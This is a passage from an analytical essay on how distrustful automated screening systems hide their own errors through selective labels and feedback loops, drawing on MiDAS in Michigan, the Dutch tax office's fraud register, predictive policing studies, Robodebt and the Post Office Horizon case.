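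Fairness measures that depend on outcomes have the same weakness. A lender can compare default rates among the men and women it accepted, but it can't compare its wrongful-flag rates for men and women, because it doesn't know which rejected applicants would have repaid. It can still compare how often it rejects each group, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* notes, since that doesn't require knowing outcomes.

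The records become even less informative if developers retrain a model on the people it accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom succeed. Retraining the model on those successes moves it to its most extreme permitted setting, because the data contain no failures to offset them.

### When distrust fills the gap

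Missing outcomes can keep even a lender with no prejudice against applicants from seeing her mistakes. If she is careful, she will admit that anywhere from 4% to 34% of the 1,000 applicants might have defaulted and that she does not know how many of her rejections were wrong. A distrustful lender with the same records is sure she does know.

A reliable estimate of the base rate from elsewhere would help the careful lender a great deal. If she learned that 10% of applicants would default, she could subtract the 40 defaults she had seen from the expected 100 and conclude that 60 of the 300 people she rejected would have defaulted. The other 240 rejections must have been mistakes, though she still would not know which ones. The distrustful lender does the same calculation but assumes that 30% of applicants would default, so she concludes that 260 of the 300 would have done so and that 87% of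 her rejections were right. In fact only 20% were right, but she cannot discover this from her records.

Distrust also widens the gap, because a stricter threshold means more rejections and so fewer observed outcomes, and it improves the visible record. If the 10,000 people in the earlier example are loan applicants, and the 5% who are untrustworthy would default, the four thresholds produce the following results.

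| Cost of a missed case relative to a wrongful flag | Assumed base rate | Applicants rejected | Share of loans repaid | Share of rejections that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% (correct) | 223 | 96.5% | 29% |
| Equal | 50% | 1,928 | 99.0% | 78% |
| Ten times | 5% (correct) | 1,262 | 98.6% | 70% |
| Ten times | 50% | 5,813 | 99.8% | 92% |

The lender in the last row has the best repayment record and the worst record on rejections, but she can see only her repayment record. The lender in the third row is right about the base rate, but her fear of defaults leads her to reject far more good applicants than bad ones.

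Knowles and colleagues mention selective labels in their 2022 paper in a passage about demoralisation, where they argue that people whom a system distrusts get fewer chances to show that they respond well to trust. The idea would also help their argument about developers, but they do not use it there. That argument relies on distrustful developers not being surprised by a high flag rate. If no outcomes exist for rejected people, even a developer who would be surprised by a wrongful flag never learns of one.

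The distrustful lender's one clue is her low default rate. If half of all applicants were bad risks, about 3.5% of her borrowers would default at the threshold in the last row, but only 0.2% do. If she knows how scores are distributed among good and bad borrowers, she can work out that applicants are much more reliable than she thought. If she has never calculated how many defaults to expect, she will probably attribute the low rate to her strict threshold and leave it unchanged.

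## How a system's output becomes evidence for itself

A lender's records don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Other records look complete only because the system's own decisions have filled the gaps. Staff may record a flag as a confirmed case of fraud. Flags may send investigators to one place, where they find more offences than anywhere else. Being flagged may also change a person's life until she fits the description. An operator who checks a system against records like these is partly checking it against the results of its own decisions.

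### Flags filed as fraud

Until February 2020, the Dutch tax office kept a register of suspected fraud called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). Its benefits department could tick a box on a person's entry to mark possible fraud. The debt collection department took the tick to mean proven fraud and refused those people payment arrangements, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament. After examining 450 files, the accounting firm PwC estimated that this may have happened to about 1,000 of the 9,084 people whom the benefits department had registered. The letter says the collectors may have had other reasons for refusing.

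PwC also found that the tax office had left nearly everyone on the register after closing their cases. The European Data Protection Board's web notice *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* (2022) reports that the Dutch regulator fined the tax office €3.7 million over the register, including €750,000 for incorrect and obsolete information.

FSV had no automatic links to other software, so a person had to be the one to treat a suspicion as a finding. Developers can build the same mistake into a screening system, which then repeats it.

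1. The system flags some claimants.
2. The agency stores each flag as a case of fraud.
3. A developer uses the stored cases to estimate how many claimants cheat, or to retrain the model.
4. The higher estimate moves the threshold, so the system flags more people.
5. The agency stores those flags too.

The worked example from the section on thresholds shows how far this can go, using the same two score curves. Of 10,000 claimants, 500 cheat, and a missed case counts ten times as much as a wrongful flag. The developer starts with the correct base rate of 5%. After each round, she uses the flag rate as her new estimate of the base rate and tests the new threshold on the previous round's files.

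| Round | Assumed base rate | Flags | Wrongful flags | Decisions that match the previous round's files | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,262 | 886 | – | 90% |
| 2 | 13% | 2,409 | 1,968 | 89% | 80% |
| 3 | 24% | 3,666 | 3,195 | 87% | 68% |
| 4 | 37% | 4,773 | 4,288 | 89% | 57% |
| 5 | 48% | 5,642 | 5,151 | 91% | 48% |
| 10 | 74% | 7,640 | 7,142 | 98% | 29% |

The estimate eventually settles near 89%, when the system flags almost all the cheats and about 8,400 of the 9,500 honest people. By then its decisions match the files almost perfectly, but only 16% of them are right. In every round, the new threshold also catches everyone already on file as a cheat. Each round's mistakes are used as the correct answers in the next round's test, so the developer sees a system that finds all the known fraud and agrees more and more closely with the evidence.

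She went wrong in the first round, although her base rate and threshold were correct. The threshold produced 886 wrongful flags and only 124 missed cases, and she counted the difference as fraud. A lower starting estimate would not have helped, because an estimate that starts at 1% rises to 4% and then to 10%, passing the true figure on the way.

The same procedure can have the opposite effect if the relative weight of the two errors changes. If they count equally and the developer starts by assuming that 20% of claimants cheat, her estimate falls to 7%, then 3%, then 1.5%, and keeps falling towards zero. The system ends up flagging hardly anyone and hides the fraud it misses. If a missed case counts about 2.8 times as much as a wrongful flag, the estimate settles at the correct 5%, because at that ratio the two errors are equally common. At five to one, it settles near 30%. A developer who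 reuses her flags will therefore overestimate dishonesty only if her system's wrongful flags outnumber the cheats it misses. Distrustful systems tend to meet that condition because they are designed to avoid missing cases.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes a similar problem in models that label photographs. Suppose some photographs show women who are either doctors or nurses, nothing in the images indicates which, and two thirds are nurses. The most accurate policy is to label every one a nurse. If those labels go into the next training set, the share of nurses in the data rises, and the data favours that policy even more strongly when the next model is trained. A model that labelled a random two thirds of the women as nurses would make more mistakes but leave the share unchanged.

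A developer of a screening system can get similar protection without making random decisions. She can store each claimant's probability of fraud instead of a yes-or-no flag, and use the average of these probabilities as her new estimate. In the worked example, the estimate then moves towards 5% from any starting point, whatever the costs of the two errors, as long as her two score curves are correct.

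Fresh labels from people also limit the damage. Taori and Hashimoto suppose that each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, and that a newly trained model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ. They prove that the total drift cannot exceed δ × (m + k) / m, however many rounds there are. With one human label for every four from the model, the drift is at most five times δ. The guarantee is weak if δ is large. In their experiments, a simple image-sorting task stayed stable, while gender bias grew considerably in a model that labelled what people in photographs were doing. In the image-sorting task, retraining made the classifier both more accurate and more biased, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the increase in bias.

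### More offences where more officers look

In predictive policing, software forecasts where crime will occur and the police send officers there. The offences those officers find then go into the data for the next forecast. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied how this might work for drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they applied a national health survey to a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated rates of drug use were similar across the city, but two areas with mostly poor, non-white residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

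Lum and Isaac applied a published algorithm from PredPol, a large vendor, to the police records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those crimes into the next forecasts. Over the simulated year, the forecast for the targeted places increasingly exceeded the forecast for everywhere else.

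The extra 20% was an assumption, and The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use predictions from a system in operation. Others objected that PredPol does not forecast drug crime and that people do not always take drugs where they live. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, Lum answered that the feedback result does not depend on the map of drug use. Even if police records were perfectly representative at first, the extra crimes discovered in the targeted places would make them unrepresentative.

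Police records can mislead even if every offence in them is real. If officers spend 90% of their time in one of two equally law-abiding areas, about nine tenths of the crimes they discover will be there. A commander who compares the totals will think the forecast that sent them there was right. If he divided each total by the number of patrols, he would see that the rates were the same.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows when such a process runs away. In its model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn contains a red ball for each crime on record in one area and a black ball for each in the other. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the area it represents. If he discovers a crime there, he adds a ball of the same colour.

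When the two areas have equal crime rates, the mix of colours eventually settles at a level that depends on chance and on the starting balls. Ensign and colleagues took starting numbers of 609 and 379 from the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents. With equal crime rates, the first area would end up with about 62% of the patrols, mainly because it started with 62% of the records. If the rates differ even slightly, the officer eventually visits only the area with the higher rate. This happens, for example, when a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% of the time in the other. The area with the higher rate adds balls faster, and each new ball makes another visit there more likely. *FairSense* (2025), a study of how the fairness of such systems changes over time, explains that a brief rise in crime or a bad forecast can start the process even without a real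 difference between the areas.

The runaway result assumes that the police learn of crimes only by discovering them on patrol. Residents also report crimes, regardless of where officers patrol. Ensign and colleagues conclude that these reports reduce the distortion but cannot remove it. In their model, however, the reduction can be very large. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight and both reflect the true crime rates, their formula gives the area with the 11% rate 53.6% of the patrols, compared with a fair share of 52.4%. But in their simulations of PredPol, the system still seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reports.

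Victims' reports may also be a poor guide to crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only crimes reported by victims. Districts where victims rarely went to the police got fewer predicted hotspots, regardless of how much crime they had.

Ensign and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the forecasting software as it is. The police would leave out of the data a share of each area's discovered crimes equal to the area's share of patrols. If an area gets 90% of the patrols, for example, they would drop 90% of the crimes discovered there. With this change, the simulated forecasts moved towards the true crime rates, though PredPol's remained erratic.

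Semsar and colleagues tested whether older methods avoid the feedback problem. They used crime records from Baltimore to simulate 300 days of policing in eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted. They compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, which sends officers where recorded crime is densest, and found feedback in both. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap between the shares of officers sent to Black and White neighbourhoods. On the final day, however, a version of hot-spot policing that used a year of records detected the most crime in six of the eight settings.

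They conclude that PredPol was fairer over the period but that its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. But by one of their measures, the racial gap in officers changed fastest in five settings under hot-spot policing based on a month of records. In some settings the bias led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland. Feedback tends to exaggerate whatever pattern the records start with, and that pattern depends on the city and on which crimes the police count.

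There is less evidence from actual policing. Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Los Angeles in which an algorithm chose the patrol areas on some days and human analysts chose them on others. The racial makeup of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. But the trial did not examine where patrols would concentrate after long use, so it does not show whether feedback would build up.

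### Predictions that come true

If an agency wrongly accuses a woman of lying on a form, nothing it does later can make the accusation true, however many databases record it. A prediction, however, can come true because someone acts on it. Suppose a lender wrongly decides that she is a bad risk and charges her a high interest rate, and she defaults because she can't afford the payments. The lender's records will show a correct prediction, even though she would have repaid an ordinary loan.

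Researchers call a prediction performative when it affects the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of this work, treats retraining on a model's own output as a special case. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show how a performative prediction can do harm. They imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. It builds a model to predict who will live another six months and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so the hospital stops treating them. But radiotherapy would have helped these patients most, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

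Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a hospital's patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without treatment. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 50% of them survive with treatment and 30% without. A standard test scores the model by the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. The model scores 0.60 while the hospital treats everyone. Once the hospital follows the model, the score rises to 0.70, because patients with fast-growing tumours lose treatment they needed and more of them die.

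A rising score can be good news. If the hospital had previously treated nobody and now treated only patients with good prospects, a rise would mean that the treatment was helping them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that interpreting the score requires knowing what the hospital did before and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad. They also prove, for the situations they consider, that a model whose probabilities match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it has changed nothing and is useless for deciding treatment.

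Distrust can change a person's conduct as well as her circumstances, as D'Cruz argued about distrust between people. Knowles and colleagues suggest, without measuring it, that someone whom several systems reject may become demoralised and behave in ways that other systems then pick up. If this does happen, those who run a system need to know how a flagged person would behave if someone trusted her, and they can't learn that from her conduct after the flag.

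Knowles and colleagues have better support for their point that scores are used outside the setting they were made for. Landlords, insurers, phone companies and employers all use credit scores for decisions that have little to do with lending. Someone who misses payments while she is in hospital gets a lower score, and an employer who sees the score but doesn't know about the hospital stay may turn her down. Without the job she finds it harder to pay her bills, and her score falls again. In Britain she can attach a note of up to 200 words to her credit report, but Knowles and colleagues know of no system that processes such notes automatically.

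A shared score makes separate judgments look more independent than they are. If five companies reject an applicant because of the same credit score, a sixth may regard the rejections as five pieces of evidence, although there is only one. Knowles and colleagues point out that when software that filters job applications marks down people who have been out of work for more than six months, it uses other employers' decisions as evidence about them. Those employers may have used similar software.

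It is hard to establish how often accusations spread in this way. Inside the Dutch tax office (the Belastingdienst), one department treated another's suspicion as proof, but investigations found much less evidence of this outside the office. According to the office's own *Rapportage Meldpunt FSV-Gegevensdeling* (2024), staff had emailed FSV information about 510 people to other organisations. Those organisations examined how they had handled the information and found no consequences for anyone. The office then invited people to report suspicions that it had passed on their details, and none of the 506 reports it received led to a further case. Both inquiries relied on organisations examining themselves, and the tax office acknowledges that it cannot rule out other disclosures.

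### How independent the investigator is

An agency could avoid the first of these problems by recording a flagged case as fraud only after an investigator confirms it. Suppose the investigators in the worked example never make a mistake, and the developer counts only confirmed cases. Her estimate then drops from 5% to 3.8% and settles at about 3.4%. This is slightly too low because nobody investigates the cheats the system passes.

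That protection depends on how often investigators clear honest people. If they confirm one in five of the wrongful flags, the estimate settles at 6%, still close to the truth, but if they confirm half, it settles at 17%. An investigator who opens a file because the system flagged it already has a reason to suspect the claimant and may read an ambiguous document as a sign of dishonesty, in which case the verdict partly reflects the flag itself.

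The Dutch register shows how little checking an investigation can involve. DutchNews' *Up to 250,000 names were on tax office's fraud 'black list'* (2021) reports PwC's finding that in 70% of the cases where officials decided someone was not entitled to a benefit, no colleague checked the decision. According to the ministry's letter, officials stopped benefits for about 250 people on the day they entered those people in the register, and for about 4,000 people they had found an irregularity but had no report on how they had handled the case. PwC did not judge whether any of the decisions was correct, so its figures do not show how many honest people the officials treated as cheats.

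A judge from outside the loop is not always more accurate. In *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026), a study of robots that learn from their own attempts, a classifier decides which attempts succeeded and is itself retrained as the robot improves. In three rounds of training, the retrained classifier accepted failures that its original version would have rejected. But a separate model that took no part in the training accepted between 28% and 46% of failures on average, more than the retrained classifier did in all but one round. Some of the classifier's errors also predated any retraining, and the robot's attempts had merely triggered them.

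An operator cannot tell from the confirmation rate whether investigators are judging cases correctly. In the first round of the worked example, the system flags 376 cheats and 886 honest people. Perfect investigators would confirm 30% of those flags. Investigators who also wrongly confirmed half of the honest people would confirm 65%, and the system would seem more than twice as good to anyone reading the monthly figures.

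## What operators of deployed systems made of rising accusations

Knowles and colleagues predict how operators of a distrustful system will react when it accuses a great many people. Several governments have run such systems for years, and what their officials said and did can be evidence for or against the prediction. A case fully supports it only if the answer to each of these questions is yes.

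1. Before the accusations rose, did those in charge say that many of the people they screened were dishonest?
2. Did they present the rise as a success?
3. Did they have evidence that the accusations were wrong, and dismiss it?

Operators' belief about how many people are dishonest has to be on record before accusations rise. Otherwise, critics can infer the belief from the number of accusations and then use it to explain that number.

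The fullest record comes from Michigan. From October 2013 to August 2015 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), find people guilty of fraud without any human decision.

### How MiDAS turned silence into fraud

Even before it had fraud-detection software, Michigan had reasons to want more fraud findings. Unemployment in the state peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 crisis, and by 2010 the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The state's auditor found in 2011 that the agency may have failed to recover hundreds of millions of dollars in fraud penalties, according to de la Garza's (2020) *States' Automated Systems Are Trapping Citizens in Bureaucratic Nightmares*. In March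 2011, Governor Rick Snyder signed a law that cut benefits from 26 weeks to 20 and paid for the software, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*.

The new system, MiDAS, cost about $47 million. Charette writes in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency planned to recover some of the cost by cutting more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. The cuts eliminated nearly the whole fraud investigation unit, according to *Code and Consequences* by Gilman (2026), a law professor who directs a legal clinic.

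1. It compared what claimants and employers had reported, going back six years.
2. Where the two conflicted, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply.
3. If the claimant did not reply, or chose certain multiple-choice answers, it recorded a finding of fraud.
4. The agency then demanded the benefits back, with interest and a penalty of four times the amount.
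5. Unless the claimant appealed within 30 days, the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

People who had stopped claiming years earlier had no reason to look at their old accounts, and the agency did not tell them to. The software's arithmetic also created some of the conflicts. Undark reports that Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before losing his job at the start of February. The agency divided that sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and claimed he had earned $723.62 a week while he was out of work.

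MiDAS used fixed rules rather than a score, so it had no threshold to set wrongly. But whether its third step made sense still depended on how common fraud was among claimants. Suppose honest people and cheats were equally likely to miss the questionnaire. Then a missed questionnaire is no evidence either way, and the chance that someone who didn't respond committed fraud is the share of cheats among everyone whose records conflict. Treating everyone who didn't respond as a cheat makes sense only if that share is more than half, or if the agency considers missed cases much worse than wrongful flags.

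Steve Gray, a lawyer who represented claimants, told Michigan Public (2015) that the system presupposed that most people on unemployment benefits were trying to cheat, when only 2% to 3% of benefits went to fraud. Charette likewise describes MiDAS as built on the assumption that anyone who claimed was trying to defraud the agency. Both were interpreting the design, and neither quotes an official who held that view. Officials gave milder reasons in public. Route Fifty's *Michigan turns to analytics to stop fraud, waste and abuse* (2013) reports that the state bought a related fraud-detection system to find out where fraud occurred and to catch improper claims before paying them. The rules of MiDAS put the burden of proof on claimants, but no official is on record as saying beforehand how many of them cheated.

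### A fivefold rise

In 2014 the agency opened 26,882 fraud cases, more than five times the usual number. MiDAS was searching six years of old claims at once, so the number might have risen even if the system had been sound. Anyone who remembered the 2011 audit had another reason to expect more cases. Officials who thought the old system had missed a lot of fraud could therefore find the increase unremarkable, even if they did not think most claimants were cheats.

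Charette reports that soon after MiDAS launched, the agency called it a huge success, saying it had come in on time and under budget and had found fraudulent claims that the old system missed. This is the best evidence from Michigan that officials treated accusations as an achievement.

The agency also nominated itself for a 2013 award from the National Association of State Chief Information Officers. The association presented that year's awards on October 14 (NASCIO, 2013), the month MiDAS began accusing people. The agency must have written its entry before accusations rose, so the entry is evidence only of what officials hoped for. Michigan won an award for "Unemployment Insurance Agency Overpayment Recovery", though the announcement does not mention MiDAS.

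Money also made the system look successful. Charette reports an increase from around $3 million to more than $69 million in little more than a year. Gilman treats these figures as annual collections, but the Wisconsin Law Review describes them as the size of the state's penalty and interest fund. The latter fits Michigan Public's *State review*, which reports that the fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, when legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. Wages taken from innocent people also added to the fund, so its growth didn't show whether the accusations were right.

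### Warnings the agency had

George Patterson, a millwright, kept a ledger of every job he did and every week he claimed. The unemployment agency accused him of fraud and said he owed $18,000. He spent $2,000 on a lawyer, and a judge found no evidence against him. The agency then accused him again over the same period, Kruth reports in *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent*. When Kruth asked about such cases, the agency said it took them seriously and had been adjusting the system since it was introduced.

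Many others reached a judge, with similar results. The Sugar Law Center, a non-profit in Detroit, fought about 500 of these cases and won nine in ten. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that, according to the auditor, judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings they reviewed. The other 92% included cases that judges modified or sent back to the agency, so not everyone in that group was proved innocent. Even in cases with no accusation of fraud, judges upheld just 21% of the agency's decisions. By April 2015, more than 26,000 appeals were waiting for a hearing.

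The agency could have assumed that people who appeal are unusual, since only about 7% of fraud cases from the period went through an appeal. Its own later figures list 4,955 cases that were settled on appeal and 62,784 that nobody appealed. But the agency was partly responsible for the low rate. It sent many letters to old addresses, and in one month of 2014 it left about 90% of the more than 260,000 calls to its helpline unanswered.

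Two pieces of evidence suggest that managers knew about the criticism and resisted it. Charette writes that the agency defended MiDAS against internal warnings about how it identified fraud. Judges criticised the system too, and one called the agency's evidence "laughable, were it not such a serious matter". Gilman cites a Detroit Free Press investigation which found that agency managers complained repeatedly about judges to a senior official of the state's hearing system, who then pressured judges who had criticised MiDAS too strongly.

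Managers who complained about a critical judge had heard the criticism, but their complaints don't show whether they believed it. They may have been protecting a program they knew to be faulty, or they may have sincerely thought that the judges were soft on cheats, which is how a distrustful person would explain away the rulings.

James Harrison is a partner at Fast Enterprises, one of the companies that built the system. His defence of it comes close to the circular reasoning Knowles and colleagues describe. He told de la Garza that the software did what the state intended and that the state would have fixed it right away if it had been wrong, so the decision to keep using it was "pretty good evidence it was never wrong". This would be good evidence if the state had been checking the accusations, but by Harrison's own account, people asked the company to turn the system off only once it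 had become a big enough issue in the newspapers.

### What the error figures counted

The agency stopped automatic findings in August 2015 and then reviewed its old cases in stages. Press reports give three different error rates from those reviews.

| Review | Cases reviewed | Who made the original finding | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished November 2016 | 22,427 | Software alone | 93% |
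| Final results, August 2017 | 40,195 | Software alone | 85% |
| Final results, August 2017 | 22,589 | Software, then an investigator | 44% |

The 93% figure comes from a review the agency did with the US Department of Labor, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). A federal appeals court later misattributed it to the state auditor, and others have repeated the mistake. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the exact count of reversals, 20,965. The other two rates are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

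The 85% covers every unappealed case that the software decided alone, presumably including the first batch. If so, the agency reversed about 74% of the remaining 17,768. Of all 62,784 cases, it reversed about 44,000, or 70%, the figure in the headline of WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). These totals exclude cases that people had already appealed. Judges rarely sided with the agency in those, so including them would probably raise the overall reversal rate a little.

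The agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, and the cases they saw may have been stronger from the start, so the last two rows don't show that an investigator halves the error rate. An error rate of 44% is also poor for a human check. Investigators had let through nearly 10,000 findings that the agency later withdrew.

Each of these percentages is the share of flags that proved wrong. Calculating the wrongful-flag rate would also require knowing how many honest claimants MiDAS screened.

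A reversal did not always mean that a person had been entitled to the money. In August 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stated that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The interim figures in its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) give a different impression. Of 6,872 reversals in cases that staff had handled, 72% involved findings based on averaging wages over a quarter, as in Grifka's case. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed that practice, and the agency dropped these cases unless the employer could supply weekly wages. Some of those claimants may have been working while they claimed benefits. But the reviews establish that in 70% of the cases the agency had imposed fourfold penalties without adequate evidence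 of dishonesty.

Even if every finding the agency upheld was real fraud, only 15% of the fully automated accusations were right. By the rule for setting a threshold, accusing everyone in that group would minimise expected harm only if a missed case were at least 5.7 times as bad as a wrongful flag. The people accused included Carmelita Colvin, who lost the chance of a job in a sheriff's office because of a fraud finding that a judge dismissed almost six years after the agency made it.

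MiDAS also had an ordinary technical fault. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a failure in importing old data, so MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed. A surprising number of accusations ought to lead someone to look for this kind of fault.

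### Indiana, the Netherlands, Australia and the Post Office

Knowles and colleagues open their argument with Indiana, relying on Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*. The governor described the state's welfare system as wasteful and fraudulent but gave no figure for how many claimants cheated. He paid for software designed to cut costs by finding people to remove from benefits, and thousands lost benefits they were entitled to. Knowles and colleagues do not report how he or his staff interpreted the number of removals. If the aim was to shrink the rolls, each removal would have counted as progress whether or not the person was honest. That would fit the motive version of the argument better than the belief version.

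A Dutch parliamentary inquiry into the childcare benefits affair criticised officials' mistrust of recipients, which followed from assuming that 80% of them were fraudsters, according to a study that Gilman quotes. Gilman does not specify whether the figure referred to all parents who received the benefit or only those already under suspicion. An estimate of 80% would be absurd for all recipients but might be defensible for a group that investigators had chosen on strong evidence.

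The tax authorities accused as many as 30,000 parents, and Gilman cites research finding that the government could not show wrongful intent in 94% of cases. Someone who expects four in five people to be cheats will not be surprised by a large number of accusations, and may even think there are too few, like the most distrustful operator in the earlier example. But Gilman also reports that officials hid information about the system and misled parliament. People who hide evidence usually know it looks bad, so by then the officials involved almost certainly knew that something was wrong.

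Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, compared welfare payments with tax records and averaged annual income across fortnights, much as MiDAS averaged wages over a quarter. The government had promised in 2015 to crack down on welfare fraud and save billions. According to Gilman, about 526,000 people, roughly one Australian in 50, received an illegitimate debt notice. A royal commission later found that fraud made up less than 0.1% of cases, though the responsible ministers had for years given the impression that it was more common.

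The government defended Robodebt long after its faults were widely known. Charette (2018) reports that more than 20% of the letters were mistaken or greatly overstated the debt, and that officials had insisted from the start that the system was working as intended. They also rejected a parliamentary group's recommendation to stop it. The scheme ended in November 2019 after a court challenge, and the government later announced refunds for more than 380,000 people. Robodebt's notices demanded money but did not formally allege fraud, so its error count is not directly comparable with Michigan's. Many recipients still felt that the state was treating them as criminals.

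Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, did not classify anybody. Knowles and colleagues report that the Post Office introduced it in 2000 amid worries about large financial losses. When faults in the software made it show shortfalls at some branches, the Post Office assumed that the people running those branches had stolen the money and prosecuted more than 700 of them.

A new accounting system that reports missing money may have exposed unnoticed thefts, or it may be adding up wrongly. The Post Office was already looking for missing money, so it was ready to blame theft. Many of the accused paid the supposed shortfall because they knew nobody would believe them over the computer's figures. Each payment could look like an admission, and it removed the shortfall from the accounts before anyone had explained it.

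| Case | Belief about dishonesty on record beforehand | Rise presented as success | Contrary evidence dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | No, critics inferred it from the design | Yes | Yes |
| Indiana | Yes, but no figure | Not reported | Not reported |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Yes, 80% | Not reported | Officials concealed information |
| Robodebt | Ministers exaggerated fraud, but gave no known figure | Officials insisted that it worked as intended | Yes |
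| Horizon | A belief that money was missing | Not reported | The accused were not believed |

No case has a clear yes in every column, though Robodebt comes closest. Michigan has the best evidence that officials celebrated the accusations and the worst evidence of what they believed about claimants, while the Dutch case is the other way round. The list also includes only scandals that became famous. An agency that held the same beliefs but noticed its mistake in the first month would not have prompted a parliamentary inquiry, so these cases can't show how often distrust keeps agencies from noticing their mistakes.

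### Other reasons for failing to act

The need for money could explain how the Michigan agency behaved, whatever its officials believed about claimants. The agency was in debt, and every unchallenged accusation brought in five times the disputed benefits. Officials who cared only about revenue would have had no reason to separate correct accusations from wrongful ones. This better explains why the state kept MiDAS than why it built it, since the state had also hoped to save on staff and replace a 30-year-old computer system.

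The staff cuts may have done more damage than any belief about how common fraud was. The agency had dismissed most of its fraud investigators, so few people were left who might have been surprised by the accusations and checked them. An experienced investigator who opened ten of these files would probably have noticed the averaged wages, but managers who saw only totals had much less evidence of a mistake.

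Staff and contractors could also avoid the question by appealing to the law. If averaging wages over a quarter is acceptable proof, then Grifka's case contains no error. The agency treated it as proof until the Department of Labor objected. Harrison told de la Garza that interpreting the law was not the software company's job. But in 2019 the appeals court held that "every reasonable agency employee" should have known that penalising people without adequate notice violated their rights, according to WNMU-FM's *State loses key ruling in lawsuit over bogus jobless fraud* (2019). The officials still escaped liability because the courts later dismissed them from the case.

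The governor's 2011 law pushed the agency to find more fraud. Later, a federal lawsuit, press coverage and the federal government pushed it to stop. Sander Levin, a Democratic congressman, demanded a review of all the fraud findings, and after the review found so many errors in the first 22,427, he demanded that the agency reopen the other 30,000. The pressure to find fraud began years before the pressure to find errors, which may be enough to explain the delay.

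Fear of blame is harder to assess, because it is hard to tell from honest confidence without seeing the internal records. Undark found that nobody involved in making or approving MiDAS admitted responsibility in the available court documents. Brian Russell, an electrician who went bankrupt after a false accusation, told de la Garza that he did not much blame the governor or his administration and saw it "more as a machine issue".

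People may also defer to a computer whatever it decides. Charette describes an argument by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of California's supreme court, about software that the US veterans' department used to rate disabilities. The software awarded much more than human raters would have, yet staff overrode only 2% of its 1.4 million assessments. Those mistakes favoured the people being assessed, so distrust cannot explain why staff let them pass. If officials leave generous errors alone as readily as harsh ones, beliefs about dishonesty aren't needed to explain why they failed to question MiDAS.

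These explanations are compatible. Michigan certainly had debt and staff cuts, while the belief about how many people are dishonest is an inference. The lawsuits involved more than a million documents, including internal emails. If those emails show how many fraud cases managers expected in 2014 and how they reacted to the count of 26,882, they would be better evidence than anything now public.

### How much benefit fraud there is

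Gilman argues that governments build a "fraud-first presumption" into these systems even though few recipients cheat on purpose. Her figures, in the table below, are lower than the rhetoric suggests, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Programme | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment insurance, 2019 | 10.6% | Improper payments from any cause |
| US food stamps, 2019 | 6.18% | Overpayments from any cause |
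| US food stamps | About 1.5% | Benefits that shops illegally trade, for example for cash |
| Medicaid (US health cover for people on low incomes), 2024 | 5.1% | Improper payments, nearly 80% of them due to missing documents |
| Australian social security | Under 0.1% | Fraud, as a share of cases |

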